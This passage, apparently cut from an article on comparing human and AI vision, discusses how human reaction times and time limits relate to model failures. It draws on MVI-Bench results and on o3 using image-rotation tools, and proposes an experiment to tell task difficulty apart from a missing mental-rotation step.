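| Colour of the scene | 85.5% | 491 ms |

Stripes of any colour made people slower and less accurate. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the three colours, but people were significantly less accurate with scene-coloured stripes than with black ones. The researchers excluded people who got less than 75% right overall, which may have made the effects look smaller.

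Older feedforward networks such as ResNet showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. Nobody could have predicted this from reaction times, because people were about equally fast with all three colours. The overall scores are not comparable, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 names while people answered same or different, but this difference in tasks does not obviously explain why the order of the colours was reversed.

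A time limit alone gives much less information than these reaction times, which at least show which condition slowed people down. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has 624 pairs of pictures, with a multiple-choice question for each pair. One picture in each pair contains something misleading, such as stools that look like mushrooms or a reflection in a mirror. Four people had five seconds per question, and a late answer counted as wrong. They were right on 98.2% of the misleading pictures. GPT-5 Chat, the best of the 18 models in the main comparison, scored 63.8%.

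The limit shows that people can nearly always answer within five seconds. It doesn't show whether they needed one second for the stools and four for the mirror, so nobody can use the published scores to check whether the models failed on the pictures that took people longer. Recording how long each answer took would have made this possible with almost no extra work. Chen and colleagues also removed many of the pairs that two small models answered correctly, which makes the gap between people and models larger than it would be on misleading pictures in general.

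Their other tests suggest that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the picture properly. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received GPT-4.1's description of each misleading picture, its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 53.9%. Its own descriptions made no difference. Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.1% to 63.1% but hardly changed GPT-5's, and two open models did worse with it, one slightly and the other clearly. In some of those cases, the models relied increasingly on what they had already written and less on the picture.

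### Shared difficulty or a missing step

Human reaction time could predict a model's failures simply because both depend on the difficulty of the task. Difficulty may also explain the match between people's and models' timing. Alternatively, people may use the extra time for a particular operation that the model cannot carry out, such as mentally rotating a letter. Developers can learn what to add to a model from reaction times only if such an operation is missing.

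Budny and colleagues tried to test this by letting o3 use tools that crop and rotate images on 400 of the harder trials. The table compares its results with those of people and the three reasoning models on the same trials.

| Task | People | Three reasoning models | o3 with image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric concepts | 58.0% | 49.3% | 66.0% |
| Counting eight shapes, apart, one colour | 96.9% | 79.2% | 100% |
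| Counting eight shapes, overlapping, one colour | 73.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Mental rotation | 75.2% | 48.4% | 88.8% |

The improvement on rotation is large and consistent with a missing step. But the comparison is between o3 with tools and an average of three models, so part of the difference may come from o3 itself. Also, once a tool has turned one letter to match the other, the model no longer has to rotate anything. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could not rotate letters reliably, but weaker evidence that they lack serial processing in general, especially since the tools did not improve performance on overlapping shapes. The models may have been unable to identify the boundaries between those shapes, and attending to the shapes one at a time would not fix that.

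A better experiment would slow people down in two different ways. Researchers could take the pairs of letters, rotate one letter in half of them, and add noise to the other half while keeping the letters upright. They would adjust the angle and the noise until people were equally fast and accurate on both kinds. If reaction time predicts a model's failures only because it tracks difficulty, the model should do about equally well on both. But if people took 2.5 seconds and were right 90% of the time on each kind, while a model was right on 88% of the noisy pairs and 60% of the rotated ones, difficulty for people could not explain the model's gap.

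Noise might still happen to be easy for that model, so the researchers would then do the rotation for it. They would show it each rotated pair again with one letter turned to match the other and, as a control, with that letter turned by an angle that leaves the two misaligned. If only the matching turn raises the model's accuracy to its level on the noisy pairs, rotation is the step it lacks.
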